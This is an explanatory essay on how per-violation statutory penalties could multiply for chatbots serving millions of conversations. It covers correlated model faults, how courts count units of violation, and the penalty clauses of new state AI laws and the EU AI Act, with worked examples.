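# Per-interaction penalties for AI systems serving millions of conversations

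## Why one model behavior can become millions of violations

A per-violation penalty is an amount of money that a law sets or caps for each breach, so the total grows with the number of breaches. American laws impose such penalties for unwanted phone calls, for collecting face scans and fingerprints without consent, and for many kinds of deceptive business practice. Since 2025, several US states have passed similar laws for chatbots. A single penalty means little to a large company, so its liability depends mainly on how many times the penalty applies.

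A robocall case shows how per-violation penalties multiply. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), a person who receives an unlawful automated call can recover at least $500, and each call is a separate violation. A jury found that ViSalus, a multi-level marketing company, had placed roughly 1.85 million such calls, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $925 million, which is $500 times the number of calls. An appeals court vacated the award in 2022 and sent it back for reconsideration on constitutional grounds, according to *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

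### One model answers everyone

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts these numbers during training, then freezes them and copies them onto thousands of servers. The company that runs the chatbot also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as how the chatbot should introduce itself or when it should suggest a crisis line. The software places this text before the user's messages. The model uses the weights, the system prompt and the conversation so far to compute a list of likely next words, picks one partly at random, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

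A chatbot's users control only what they type. The company supplies the rest, which is the same for everyone using the same version of the product. If the system prompt omits a warning that the law requires, the warning is missing from every conversation where the law requires it. In a call center with a thousand employees, by contrast, each employee misremembers the script differently, and a careless one harms only the callers they speak to.

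Ordinary software around the model (timers, age checks, filters) can also fail for every user at once, and several of the new legal duties depend on it. *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), a survey of state statutes by the law firm Cooley, gives some examples. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users who are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. If an engineer sets the timer to four hours, every minor who chats for longer than three hours goes without a timely reminder. Utah requires mental health chatbots to repeat a disclosure when a user returns after more than seven days away, and a bug in how the software stores the date of the last visit could suppress that disclosure for every returning user. New York requires AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the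 user to crisis services. A fault here would more likely be in the model's weights, since a model that training has left poor at recognizing indirect phrasing will tend to miss it from any user.

An error in one company's system prompt affects only that company's product, but an error in the model's weights can affect every product that other businesses have built on the same model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported more than two million business customers in its July 2026 post *Building abundant intelligence*. Whether the developer or the business is liable for a violation depends on whom the statute names. SB 243, for instance, places its duties on the operator.

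### How many conversations

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. By September 29, OpenAI was citing a collective 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

In mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts (messages from users) a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*. It had a little over 500 million weekly users at the time, or about five prompts a day for each. If that ratio has held, ChatGPT now handles something like 6 billion prompts a day. The ratio may have risen, since OpenAI reports that people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. But the newest users may send fewer messages, so 6 billion is only a guess at the order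 of magnitude.

Not all of this traffic counts toward any one penalty. A state law generally covers only conversations with some connection to that state, and a single conversation may contain one prompt or fifty. Still, at the mid-2025 rate, Americans sent ChatGPT 1.85 million prompts about every eight minutes, which matches the total number of telemarketing calls in the ViSalus case.

### Occasional and correlated failures

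Some failures are occasional. The model's random choice of words goes badly, or a user phrases a question in a way that causes an error, and the next conversation is fine. Such failures occur more or less independently across conversations. If a chatbot holds one million conversations and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing like this, the expected number of failures is 100, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around that average) of about 10. That is predictable enough for a company to plan for.

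A correlated failure is a fault that appears in many conversations at once because they share one model or setting. It recurs wherever the triggering conditions arise, until somebody changes the model or setting. Suppose a new release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that breaks the law in a tenth of all conversations, perhaps those with minors. Over a million conversations, the expected number of failures is 100 (0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000), but the company has a 999-in-1,000 chance of seeing none and a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing about 100,000. The standard deviation is roughly 3,160, compared with 10 for independent failures with the same average.

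Many real faults are probably a mixture. Training might leave a model with a tendency to claim to be human in 2 percent of the conversations where a user asks. Chance still decides which users get the false answer, but the 2 percent is common to all of them. Write N for the number of conversations and p for the failure rate, and suppose that the company does not know in advance what p its release will turn out to have. If conversations are independent once p is settled, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is

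N × (average of p(1 − p)) + N² × (variance of p)

The first term reflects chance variation between individual conversations and grows in proportion to N, the number of conversations. The second reflects uncertainty about the shared fault and grows with N squared. Chance variation may dominate when there are only a handful of conversations. With millions, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the shared fault, unless the company knows its failure rate almost exactly.

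A single correction, however, ends a correlated failure for every user. Such failures are also easier to notice, since 100,000 affected users will usually produce more complaints than 100. The number of violations therefore depends heavily on how long the fault stays live. At the mid-2025 volume, a fault affecting one US prompt in a thousand would reach a million prompts in just over three days.

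People disagree about what the number of violations measures. One can argue that each user suffered a separate wrong. A minor who got no reminder is no better off because a million others got none either, and a company that reaches more people can do more harm. But the company may have made only one mistake, in which case the count reflects the product's popularity more than how badly anyone behaved. Both arguments seem right as far as they go. How much weight each deserves depends on whether the penalty is supposed to track harm or blame, and a statute with a fixed sum per violation usually does not settle that.

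### Who collects the money

A civil penalty is money a government recovers for a breach of law, usually without proving that anyone lost anything. A regulator or a state attorney general brings the case, and the money generally goes to public funds rather than to the people affected. According to Cooley, all the state chatbot laws in effect as of October 2025 provided for civil penalties per violation, and state authorities enforced them.

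Statutory damages are sums set by law that private people can recover without proving how much they lost, unlike actual damages, which approximate the monetary harm in the particular case. The TCPA gives the recipient of an unlawful call the greater of their actual monetary loss or $500. SB 243 was the first state chatbot law to expressly let users sue, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. Users must prove that they were injured to bring that claim, but the fixed sum spares them from proving how large the injury was.

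A company can face both government penalties and private damages over the same calls, because the Federal Communications Commission enforces the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) and private plaintiffs can sue under it.

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue a defendant on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the class members share the money recovered after lawyers' fees. Courts allow this only where the claims raise common questions. Correlated failures suit class actions fairly well because every claim involves the same weights, prompt and missing warning. When failures are occasional, each conversation went wrong in its own way and a court might have to examine them one at a time, so a class action is a poor fit.

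Many statutes allow a higher sum for a willful violation, meaning one that the defendant committed knowingly or recklessly. The TCPA allows up to $1,500 a call. A fault in a chatbot could plausibly start producing willful violations once the company learns of it. If the company first hears of a defective prompt when a complaint reaches its legal department in April, the violations from March look accidental. If it then leaves the prompt unchanged, the violations in May are much harder to excuse.

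### Why legislatures fix a sum

Making a company pay only for the harm it did works poorly when the harm is small or hard to express in money, as many of these harms are. A person who answers a recorded sales call loses a minute and some patience. Courts have no good way to price that, and any price they set would probably be less than the fee for filing the suit. Almost nobody would sue, so a company could impose the same small harm a million times and pay for none of it. The Congressional Research Service describes statutory damages as an alternative way to recover money when actual damages are hard to prove.

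The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is a machine. The user may have a fair grievance but can seldom put a dollar amount on the harm. The fixed sum matters much less when the harm is grave. Cooley notes that groups of parents have sued chatbot providers over alleged harm to their children. In such a case, actual damages could far exceed $1,000 if the parents can prove them.

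A fixed sum gives one annoyed person a reason to go to court. Class actions address the same problem by pooling claims that would not be worth bringing individually. Together, they may create a much stronger incentive to sue than either would need to provide alone. At $5 a call, the claims against ViSalus would still have totaled more than $9 million, which is probably enough for a lawyer to take the case.

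Legislatures can limit class recoveries when they want to. The Truth in Lending Act, which governs disclosures to borrowers, caps total liability in a class action at $1 million or 1 percent of the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. The TCPA has no such cap. In an earlier case, defendants asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the ViSalus appeal, to read a limit into a statute that did not state one. The court refused because doing so would have undercut what Congress intended. That is a fair reading of the text, but it is weaker evidence that anyone in Congress had pictured violations in the millions.

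### The formula and who sets each term

The calculation underneath all of this is short:

exposure = sum per violation × number of violations

Exposure means the largest total that a defendant could owe, which may be far more than it ends up paying. If each failing conversation counts once, then

number of violations = conversations × failure rate

The relevant conversation count is the daily number of conversations the statute covers, times the number of days the fault lasts. The failure rate is the share of those conversations in which the triggering conditions arise, times the chance of a failure when they do. That chance is close to 1 for a missing warning or a wrong timer.

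Each statute sets the amount per violation, but some give courts more room to adjust it than others. The TCPA's basic $500 leaves very little room. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which deals with consumer credit records, allows between $100 and $1,000, so 1.85 million violations would total between $185 million and $1.85 billion. The Copyright Act allows between $750 and $30,000, as the court considers just. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act directs courts to weigh how frequent, persistent and intentional the violations were. A cap like the one in the Truth in Lending Act instead stops the total from rising once violations pass a certain number.

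Courts choose the amount per violation within a range and decide whether a violation was willful. Where the statute doesn't define the unit of violation, they also decide whether to count messages, conversations, people or days. In extreme cases they may reduce the total. The number of violations depends on the evidence, and in the ViSalus case the jury determined it. For a chatbot, the obvious evidence would be the operator's own logs, if it has kept them.

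The company largely determines how many conversations its system has and how often the system fails. Growth in conversations can raise the company's exposure even if its conduct doesn't change. Weekly users rose from 900 million in February 2026 to 1.2 billion in September, so the same fault at the same failure rate would have produced a third more violations per day, assuming the same use per person. Testing before release lowers the failure rate, though probably never to zero. After release, the company can limit its exposure mainly by fixing faults sooner. Halving the number of days a fault stays live halves the exposure, just as halving the failure rate would.

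## How courts and statutes count violations

The unit of violation is whatever the law treats as one breach. Changing the unit can change a company's exposure by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that it is a licensed counselor, and the company takes 30 days to fix the fault. In that time 100,000 people see the claim, across 250,000 conversations and 600,000 separate messages, and 2,000 of them pay for a subscription because of it. California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law each allow up to $2,500 per violation. Under either one, the exposure would be:

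| Unit of violation | Number of violations | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Each false message | 600,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Each conversation | 250,000 | $625 million |
| Each person reached | 100,000 | $250 million |
| Each person harmed | 2,000 | $5 million |
| Each day | 30 | $75,000 |
| Each defect | 1 | $2,500 |

These numbers are made up, but courts or legislatures have used something close to every unit in the table. The units also differ in what a plaintiff has to prove.

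### The possible units

In 1887, the U.S. Supreme Court held that each letter put into or taken out of the post office in breach of a federal statute was a separate violation. Reader's Digest later agreed in a consent order (a binding settlement with the Federal Trade Commission) not to use simulated checks in its promotions, but the government alleged that it then mailed 13,898,521 "Travel Checks" and 4,042,000 "Cash-Convertible Bonds." In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated each letter as a separate violation and assessed $1.75 million, slightly under ten cents per item. When every copy is the same, a plaintiff can count violations with only a specimen and the size of the mailing. A chatbot words its false claim differently each time, so a plaintiff would have to search the operator's logs or estimate the number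 from a sample.

A contact, such as a phone call or a conversation, may contain several false statements and still count once. A California trial court used sales calls as the unit in a case against Ashford University, a private university, and awarded $22 million at $9 per misleading call. That implies more than two million violations, although the trial court wrongly included some calls, according to Severson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (2024), a law firm's case summary. Here the plaintiff must prove how many contacts took place and also that they were misleading. Phone records establish only the first. (Illinois's highest court took a similar approach to fingerprint scans under the state's biometric privacy law.)

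California's leading case on counting violations by the number of people is *People v. Superior Court* (1973), known as *Jayhill* after one of the defendants. The state's attorney general sued door-to-door encyclopedia sellers for false advertising and sought $2,500 for each misrepresentation. He alleged that Jayhill made at least 25, which would have meant $62,500 for every customer its salesmen approached. The Supreme Court of California found it unreasonable to assume that the legislature intended so large a penalty for soliciting one potential customer. It held that the number of violations depends on the number of people to whom a defendant made misrepresentations, not on how many each person heard. A plaintiff therefore has to show how many different people received them. That may be hard in a chatbot case, since one person can hold several accounts or use the product without signing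 in.

A narrower count includes only people who lost something. In *People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (1979), the California Court of Appeal described an earlier case against Bestline Products, which had used false claims to recruit distributors for its cleaning products. Some 10,000 people attended its meetings, and 3,000 of them signed up and paid at least $3,000 each. The trial court imposed $1 million on the corporate defendants. The reviewing court accepted a count of at least 3,000 violations, which made the penalty about $330 per violation. Sales records can prove such a count. If the harm is distress or bad advice, a plaintiff would have to show what happened to each person, and fixed sums are supposed to remove that difficulty.

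When a statute counts violations by the day, the plaintiff mainly has to prove when the breach began and ended. The number of users affected does not affect the calculation. A New York statute on social media companies works this way, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies* page.

Products and defects are easy to confuse, but a single defect can run through every copy of a product. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the count included 35,343 sets of instructions that accompanied surgical implants. Counting these instructions was close to counting products, and the relevant evidence was how many had gone out. To count defects, a plaintiff has to separate one fault from another, perhaps by showing that a missing warning and a false claim came from different settings. The number of copies sold or conversations held would then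 affect the penalty only if the court could consider it when setting the amount.

### What California courts have found reasonable

The *Jayhill* rule works for door-to-door salesmen, who speak to one household at a time. It is harder to apply to newspaper advertisements, because nobody knows how many subscribers noticed a particular page. The California Court of Appeal faced that problem in a 1979 case usually called *Olson*. A real estate broker had advertised a list of 406 homes as sold within days. About 176 were new homes that the broker had under contract long before they sold, but whose listing agreements were dated the day of sale. Another 51 had not sold within the advertised time.

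Prosecutors wanted to use the newspapers' circulation as the number of violations. The *Los Angeles Times* had a circulation of more than a million, so a single edition could have led to penalties above $2.5 billion under each statute. The trial judge had allowed only one violation of each statute per edition, or at most $40,000 for eight publications.

The appeals court rejected both. It did not believe that the legislature had contemplated billions of dollars in penalties for one advertisement, and it thought that such a reading would violate due process. It also noted that subscribers do not read every advertisement, so a subscriber is hardly a "person solicited" in the *Jayhill* sense. Instead, a publication would count as at least one violation, with another for each person who read the advertisement or responded by buying or inquiring. The court reasoned that this count would be reasonably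 related to the advertiser's actual or potential gain, and suggested that expert testimony and circumstantial evidence could prove the number of violations.

Later courts accepted counts closer to circulation when an advertiser had chosen its audience. The California Court of Appeal discussed two of these cases in *Johnson & Johnson*. In the first, from 1993, an attorney had mailed misleading offers to homeowners, and the court approved counting every letter sent, whether or not anyone read it. In the second, from 2013, the court allowed the state to count violations by a tax preparation company using a percentage of its advertisements' gross circulation, with the television audience taken from Nielsen ratings.

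A chatbot's reply is probably more like a door-to-door sales pitch than a newspaper advertisement, because the software writes it for one person, who asked a question and is presumably reading the answer. A false statement on the chatbot's sign-up page would be more like the advertisement in *Olson*, since many visitors may scroll past it.

Even so, a court can choose a unit that doesn't depend on the size of the audience. *People v. Overstock* (2017), also from the California Court of Appeal, concerned an online retailer that displayed misleading comparison prices beside its own. The trial judge counted the days on which the retailer broke the law. He also considered counting the Californians who saw the offending pages or the sales made through them, but rejected both partly because they would have led to penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

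For the period up to October 2008, the judge set a daily penalty of $3,500, consisting of $1,000 for each of three misleading ways of calculating the comparison price and $500 for a lack of controls. After the retailer dropped one of the methods and introduced a team to check prices, the daily penalty fell to $2,000. The appeals court affirmed the total of $6,828,000. The judge counted days and types of fault rather than the thousands of product pages involved.

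Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon asked for a count by days too, and lost. Ethicon had sold pelvic mesh implants with instructions and marketing that concealed serious risks. The trial court counted every communication it could quantify since October 2008, finding 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law:

| Type of communication | Violations |
|---|---|
| Printed marketing that sales staff ordered for doctors | 41,277 |
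| Instructions for the implants | 35,343 |
| Visits to the product website | 29,011 |
| Health fairs, patient events and other field marketing | 26,477 |
| Sponsored meals | 8,199 |
| Sales visits to doctors | 8,191 |
| Materials requested through a telephone hotline | 4,792 |
| Professional training presentations | 61 |

The trial court also found 121,844 violations of the False Advertising Law and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each violation under either statute, for a total of nearly $344 million. On appeal, Ethicon argued that violations should be counted by the day or based on how often patients needed another operation. The second method would have been closer to counting people harmed. The California Court of Appeal rejected both methods because Ethicon had aimed its materials at doctors and at patients with particular conditions, which made it reasonable to treat each communication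 as an opportunity for gain.

The appeals court struck out almost $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors, sponsored lunches and health fairs. The trial judge had found that Ethicon trained its sales staff to mislead, but nobody had shown what they actually said. The court upheld the penalties for printed brochures based on a rough estimate of their number. The state's accountant had worked from orders, extrapolating from one salesperson's history, and had not allowed for brochures that were never handed out. The judges would have preferred such an allowance, but Ethicon admitted that it could not tell how many it had distributed, and it never proposed a way to correct the estimate. The final award was about $302 million.

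Chatbot logs could supply the evidence that was missing for the oral statements, because they can preserve the exact words of each reply. Without logs, a system prompt that encourages a false claim might be little better as evidence than Ethicon's sales training, because it shows what the company told the model to do but not how often the model did it. A prompt or timer might be enough by itself if it guarantees the failure, for example by preventing every user from receiving a warning.

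Appeals courts in California ask only whether the trial judge abused a broad discretion in counting violations. They can approve counting days in one case and communications in another without deciding that either is the best unit, which is why the awards in *Overstock* and *Johnson & Johnson* look inconsistent. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, which covers false advertising, the court must impose a penalty of up to $2,500 "for each violation." The section lists factors for setting the amount, including the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct, but doesn't define a violation. The Unfair Competition Law uses the same wording. Courts therefore ask what the legislature could sensibly have meant in the circumstances, including how the defendant reached people and what it stood to gain.

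Because there is a maximum and no minimum, a judge can also offset a high count with a low sum, as the $9 calls in the Ashford case show. The prosecutors in *Olson* argued roughly this, saying that the theoretical count could be high and the judge could be trusted to set a reasonable total. The court answered that it still had to decide what "each violation" meant. That seems right, since the count determines the maximum total penalty even when nobody pays that much. A larger count also makes any given award look more moderate. In both *Overstock* and *Johnson & Johnson*, the appeals judges noted that the award was well below the statutory maximum when they rejected claims that it was excessive.

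The number of violations can also raise the penalty for each one. It is one of the listed factors, and the trial judge in *Johnson & Johnson* cited the hundreds of thousands of violations as a reason for choosing $1,250 per violation rather than a lower amount. That amount was then multiplied by the same large number. Courts lack this flexibility under a statute with a rigid amount, such as the $500 minimum for robocalls, so the choice of what counts as one violation nearly determines the total.

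### Wording that settles the unit

Legislatures can avoid much of this argument by naming the unit of violation. Under the New York statute, a social media company faces up to $15,000 "per violation per day." The New York State Senate page lists three breaches: failing to post terms of service, failing to submit a required report on time, and materially omitting or misrepresenting information in that report. One breach lasting 30 days would carry a maximum penalty of $450,000, regardless of how many users the company had. A company that fixes the violation within 30 days of being notified pays no civil penalty.

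California chose the opposite approach in a statute on children's online privacy. *Civil Code section 1798.99.35* sets maximums of $2,500 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. With 100,000 affected children, one negligent violation would carry a maximum of $250 million. Courts would not have to choose whether to count days, messages or people, but they might still have to decide whether "affected" covers every child who used the product or only those to whom the breach made some difference. Only the attorney general can sue, as in New York, and would need to know which users were children. A business that substantially complied with certain requirements gets 90 days to cure a violation before it owes anything.

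A third design counts a whole campaign and scales the penalty with its size, so nobody has to prove how many recipients opened the envelope. A federal postal statute, available on govinfo, applies this design to people who evade or disobey certain postal orders. The maximum penalty is $50,000 for a mailing of fewer than 50,000 pieces and $100,000 for one of 50,000 to 100,000 pieces. Each additional 10,000 pieces adds $10,000, up to a total of $2 million at two million pieces. For a mailing as large as the 13.9 million "Travel Checks," the maximum would be about 14 cents per piece.

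### Double breaches and continuing violations

In California, any act that violates the False Advertising Law also violates the Unfair Competition Law, and the legislature made the penalties cumulative. One misleading brochure can therefore draw penalties of up to $5,000. The court in *Johnson & Johnson* counted 275,195 violations from roughly 153,000 communications this way. The total was less than double only because the deadlines for suing differed. Liability for unfair competition went back to October 2008 and for false advertising to October 2009, so communications from the intervening year counted once and later ones twice.

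That seems inconsistent with *Jayhill*, where the court counted 25 false statements to one customer as a single violation. But *Jayhill* interpreted one statute, while the double penalty depends on the legislature's express decision to let two statutes operate together. Criminal law is stricter by default, allowing separate punishments only if each offense requires proof of a fact that the other does not, a test described in the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. California's two statutes would probably fail this test, since proving false advertising also proves unfair competition. For a chatbot company, the number of overlapping statutes could matter as much as the number of faults. A false claim to be a counselor, for example, might breach both a chatbot statute and a general ban on deception.

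A court can also reduce the count by treating repeated violations as one continuing violation. The Federal Trade Commission Act, as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's 1980 *Reader's Digest* opinion, makes each separate violation of a Commission order a separate offense, but if the violation is a "continuing failure or neglect to obey," each day counts as one offense. The court counted the letters in the publisher's two promotions, though it could have counted only days under the second rule.

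Whether violations are counted by time or by act often depends on the kind of duty. When a company fails to post its terms of service as required, the only obvious way to divide the violation is by time. A company that mails misleading letters acts again with each letter. Chatbots can fit either description. A missing warning resembles the unposted terms, because one omission in a system prompt persists until someone fixes it. But the duty to warn may arise again in every conversation, so each failure could be a new breach. False claims that the model generates are easier to treat as separate acts.

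One problem with counting violations by the day is that a slow investigation increases the total. Overstock argued that the authorities had let its penalties mount for years before suing. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument, partly because Overstock had not raised it at trial. The company had also known of the investigation since 2007, agreed to delay the lawsuit, and kept using the misleading prices in the meantime. A company that did not know it was being investigated would have a better argument.

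### One decision or many wrongs

The best authority for counting violations by company decision comes from labor law. In *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court considered 32 criminal counts against an employer and several managers for underpaying employees and keeping inadequate records. Prosecutors treated each breach toward a single employee in a single week as a separate offense. At up to $10,000 per count, the maximum fine was $320,000. The trial judge dismissed all but three counts, one for each type of duty, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. It held that the statute punished a course of conduct, so all violations that came from one purpose or impulse were a single offense. For example, a manager who wrongly decided that some activity was not work, and so left it unpaid, committed one offense regardless of how many paychecks were affected.

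An engineer who sets a chatbot's reminder timer to four hours instead of three seems to be in much the same position as that manager. On this view, counting each conversation as a violation punishes the company repeatedly for one choice.

Justice William Douglas's 1952 dissent is a good statement of the case for counting each person. He reasoned that because the statute required an employer to pay "each of his employees" the minimum wage, willfully underpaying one employee was a complete crime, and underpaying a second wronged another person. He wrote that "course of conduct" was the Court's term and appeared nowhere in the statute. The same reasoning would apply to a law that gives each user a right to know that they are talking to a machine.

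The majority's reasoning is also narrower than it first appears. An early version of the bill had made each underpaid employee a separate offense with a maximum fine of $500. Congress removed that language and raised the maximum to $10,000, which suggests it accepted fewer offenses in exchange for larger fines. A statute with a maximum of $2,500 shows no sign of such an exchange, and one payment of $2,500 would be negligible to a company with a billion users. The case was also criminal, and the justices observed that Congress had expressly based civil liability on what an employer owed each employee, so even this employer could have faced a separate civil claim from everyone it underpaid. They also conceded that it would be "self-deceptive to claim that only one answer is possible."

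*Jayhill* is closer to the chatbot case in some ways. The attorney general attached some of the companies' sales dialogues to his complaint, so the salesmen were allegedly working from scripts, much as a chatbot works from a system prompt. The Supreme Court of California still counted one violation per customer, rather than treating thousands of solicitations as a single one. It did not discuss the one-decision argument, so the case does not refute it.

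It can also be hard to say how many decisions a company made. A fault may have emerged during training without anyone at the company choosing it, although somebody chose to release the model. If managers then receive complaints and leave the fault in place, that looks like a second decision, and keeping it in the next version might be a third. The Supreme Court treated a wholly distinct managerial decision as a separate offense. Proving a separate decision would require internal emails and meeting notes, which are usually harder to get than a user count.

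Counting every interaction can overstate the wrong done to each user. Someone who reads the same false claim in ten conversations has a somewhat worse grievance than someone who reads it once, but hardly one ten times as bad. For duties owed to individuals, counting each person once, as in *Jayhill*, seems the most defensible default. The penalty then reflects every user who was wronged, but doesn't grow with the number of conversations each user had. The amount per person can still depend on whether the company chose the fault or merely failed to notice it, at least where the statute lets a court adjust that amount.

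## What AI laws charge and how the first lawsuits count

Most of the new AI statutes set a penalty per violation without defining a violation, so courts will have to choose among the units above. A few legislatures limited the total in other ways. The table compares seven laws. Curing a violation means fixing it after a warning to avoid the penalty.

| Law | Sum | Unit | Limit on the total | Chance to cure | Who can bring a case |
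|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | Violation, undefined | None | None stated | Injured users |
| California AI transparency law | $5,000 | Day | None | None stated | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
| Texas AI law | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not; $2,000 to $40,000 a day if it continues | Violation (undefined) or day | None | Yes | Attorney general |
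| Nevada AB 406 | Up to $15,000 | Violation, undefined | None | None stated | State |
| Oregon SB 1546 | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | Violation, undefined | None | None stated | Injured users |
| Idaho chatbot law | $1,000 | Violation, undefined | $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater | None stated | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches | Infringement | The maximum fine | None stated | Regulators |

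### How the penalty clauses differ

California's AI transparency law requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to mark their output as AI-made and offer a free tool for detecting it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* sets the penalty at $5,000 per violation and counts each day in breach as a separate violation. A company that left every picture unmarked for a year would owe $1,825,000, however many pictures it produced. The clause doesn't say "up to," so a judge apparently could not reduce the sum for a trivial lapse. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the law's start from January to August 2026 and extended some duties to large online platforms and camera makers, starting on later dates.

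About a year after passing the transparency law, the same legislature passed SB 243, the companion chatbot law that lets users sue for $1,000 per violation. The penalties may differ partly because of who sues. A daily penalty works for an attorney general, who collects it once for the public. It would be awkward in private suits because thousands of users would have to share each day's $5,000, so a legislature that wants individuals to sue needs to give each of them a separate sum.

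That still doesn't require counting conversations, since SB 243 could have set the amount at $1,000 per user. Under its current wording, a minor who wasn't shown ten of the required reminders might be able to claim either $1,000 or $10,000. Oregon's SB 1546, a 2026 companion chatbot law that takes effect in January 2027, leaves the same question open.

Nevada's 2025 law AB 406 bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. One false line on a sign-up page could be a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $15,000. If the chatbot made the same claim in 100,000 conversations, and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

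Texas sets the highest penalties. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI systems with the aim of encouraging self-harm or crime. Under the penalty section, which FindLaw reproduces, the court decides whether each violation is curable. The penalty is at least $10,000 for a curable violation that the company failed to cure and at least $80,000 for an uncurable one.

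This distinction seems to fit a defect better than a conversation. A company can rewrite a system prompt, but it can't undo last month's conversation. If every conversation were a violation, nearly all of them would be uncurable and the chance to cure would mean little. One uncurable defect would cost between $80,000 and $200,000, while 100,000 uncurable violations would cost at least $8 billion, and the statute would not allow the court to go lower. The separate daily penalty for a continued violation also suggests that the legislature was thinking of faults that persist, although a court could read the text differently.

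The Texas law also shields a company from liability if it discovers a violation through feedback or testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A violation found through internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. An internal test report could therefore be a defense in Texas, though elsewhere it might prove that later violations were willful. The clause does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds, which seems a serious gap if the fault is in a system already in use.

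The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect on July 1, 2027, is the only state law here with a cap. An operator reaches the $500,000 limit at 500 violations. Further violations add nothing to the penalty unless actual damages exceed $500,000. The clause that sets the cap doesn't specify whether it applies per year, per lawsuit or for all time, which could matter a great deal to a repeat offender.

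Idaho exempts the developer of a model from liability when another company offers the chatbot to the public. Suppose a fault in a model's weights affects chatbots from 100 different operators. Each operator could owe $500,000, for a total of $50 million, while the developer that caused the fault would owe nothing under this law. The operators might try to recover the money from the developer if their contracts allow it, but a small business may not have been able to negotiate such a term.

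The EU AI Act caps fines according to the size of the company. For most breaches, including failure to tell people they are talking to a machine, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For practices the Act bans outright, the maximum is €35 million or 7 percent. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts in each case. A separate provision lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent.

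Regulators consider the number of people affected when they set a fine, but that number can't raise the maximum. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the 3 percent limit is €300 million whether a fault reached a thousand users or a hundred million, if regulators treat the fault as one infringement. This keeps the total from growing out of proportion to the company's size. But turnover is a poor measure of the harm a particular fault did, since much of a large company's revenue may come from products that worked properly.

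### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has two million users who each hold 50 conversations a year, for a total of 100 million conversations a year. The law sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

In the first scenario, the chatbot fails in 0.1 percent of conversations, and each failure is independent of the others. The expected number of failing conversations is 100,000. To find the number of people affected, write p for the chance that one conversation fails and n for the number of conversations per user. A user escapes every failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

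people affected = users × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 0.001 and n = 50, about 4.9 percent of users (about 97,600 people) experience at least one failure. Few of them experience more than one, so the penalty is similar whether the court counts conversations ($100 million) or people ($97.6 million), and the parties would have little reason to argue about which is right.

In the second scenario, a missing warning affects every conversation, so 100 million conversations fail, but the number of people is still two million. The penalty is $100 billion if counted per conversation and $2 billion if counted per person.

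The gap can also appear without a higher failure rate, when failures cluster among a few users. In a third scenario, an unusual account setting triggers the fault in every conversation held by 2,000 users and in no one else's. That again makes 100,000 failing conversations, or 0.1 percent of the total. Counting conversations gives $100 million, as in the first scenario, but counting people gives only $2 million.

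| Unit or cap | Independent failures in 0.1% of conversations | Every conversation of 2,000 users | Every conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | $100 million | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Each person | $97.6 million | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Each day | $365,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Idaho's cap | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The daily totals are correct only if the fault lasts all year and at least one conversation fails every day, which is nearly certain with an average of 274 failures a day. At the $5,000 daily rate in California's transparency law, each daily total would be $1,825,000. Idaho's figure is correct only if actual damages are below the cap.

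The ratio between the first two rows is the average number of failures per affected person, which is about 1.02 for the independent failures and 50 in both correlated cases. Independent failures can also produce a large ratio, but only when they are common. If each conversation had a 1 percent chance of failing, the ratio would be about 1.27. At 10 percent it would be about 5, but a company would probably have noticed a failure rate that high.

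How quickly the company fixes a fault also changes the comparison. Suppose every conversation fails, but the company fixes the fault after a week. If conversations are spread evenly and randomly over the year, about 1.9 million conversations fail and about 1.2 million people are affected. The total penalty is then about $1.9 billion if counted by conversation, $1.2 billion if counted by person, and $7,000 if counted by day. The choice between people and conversations matters much less here, because most users had only one or two conversations that week.

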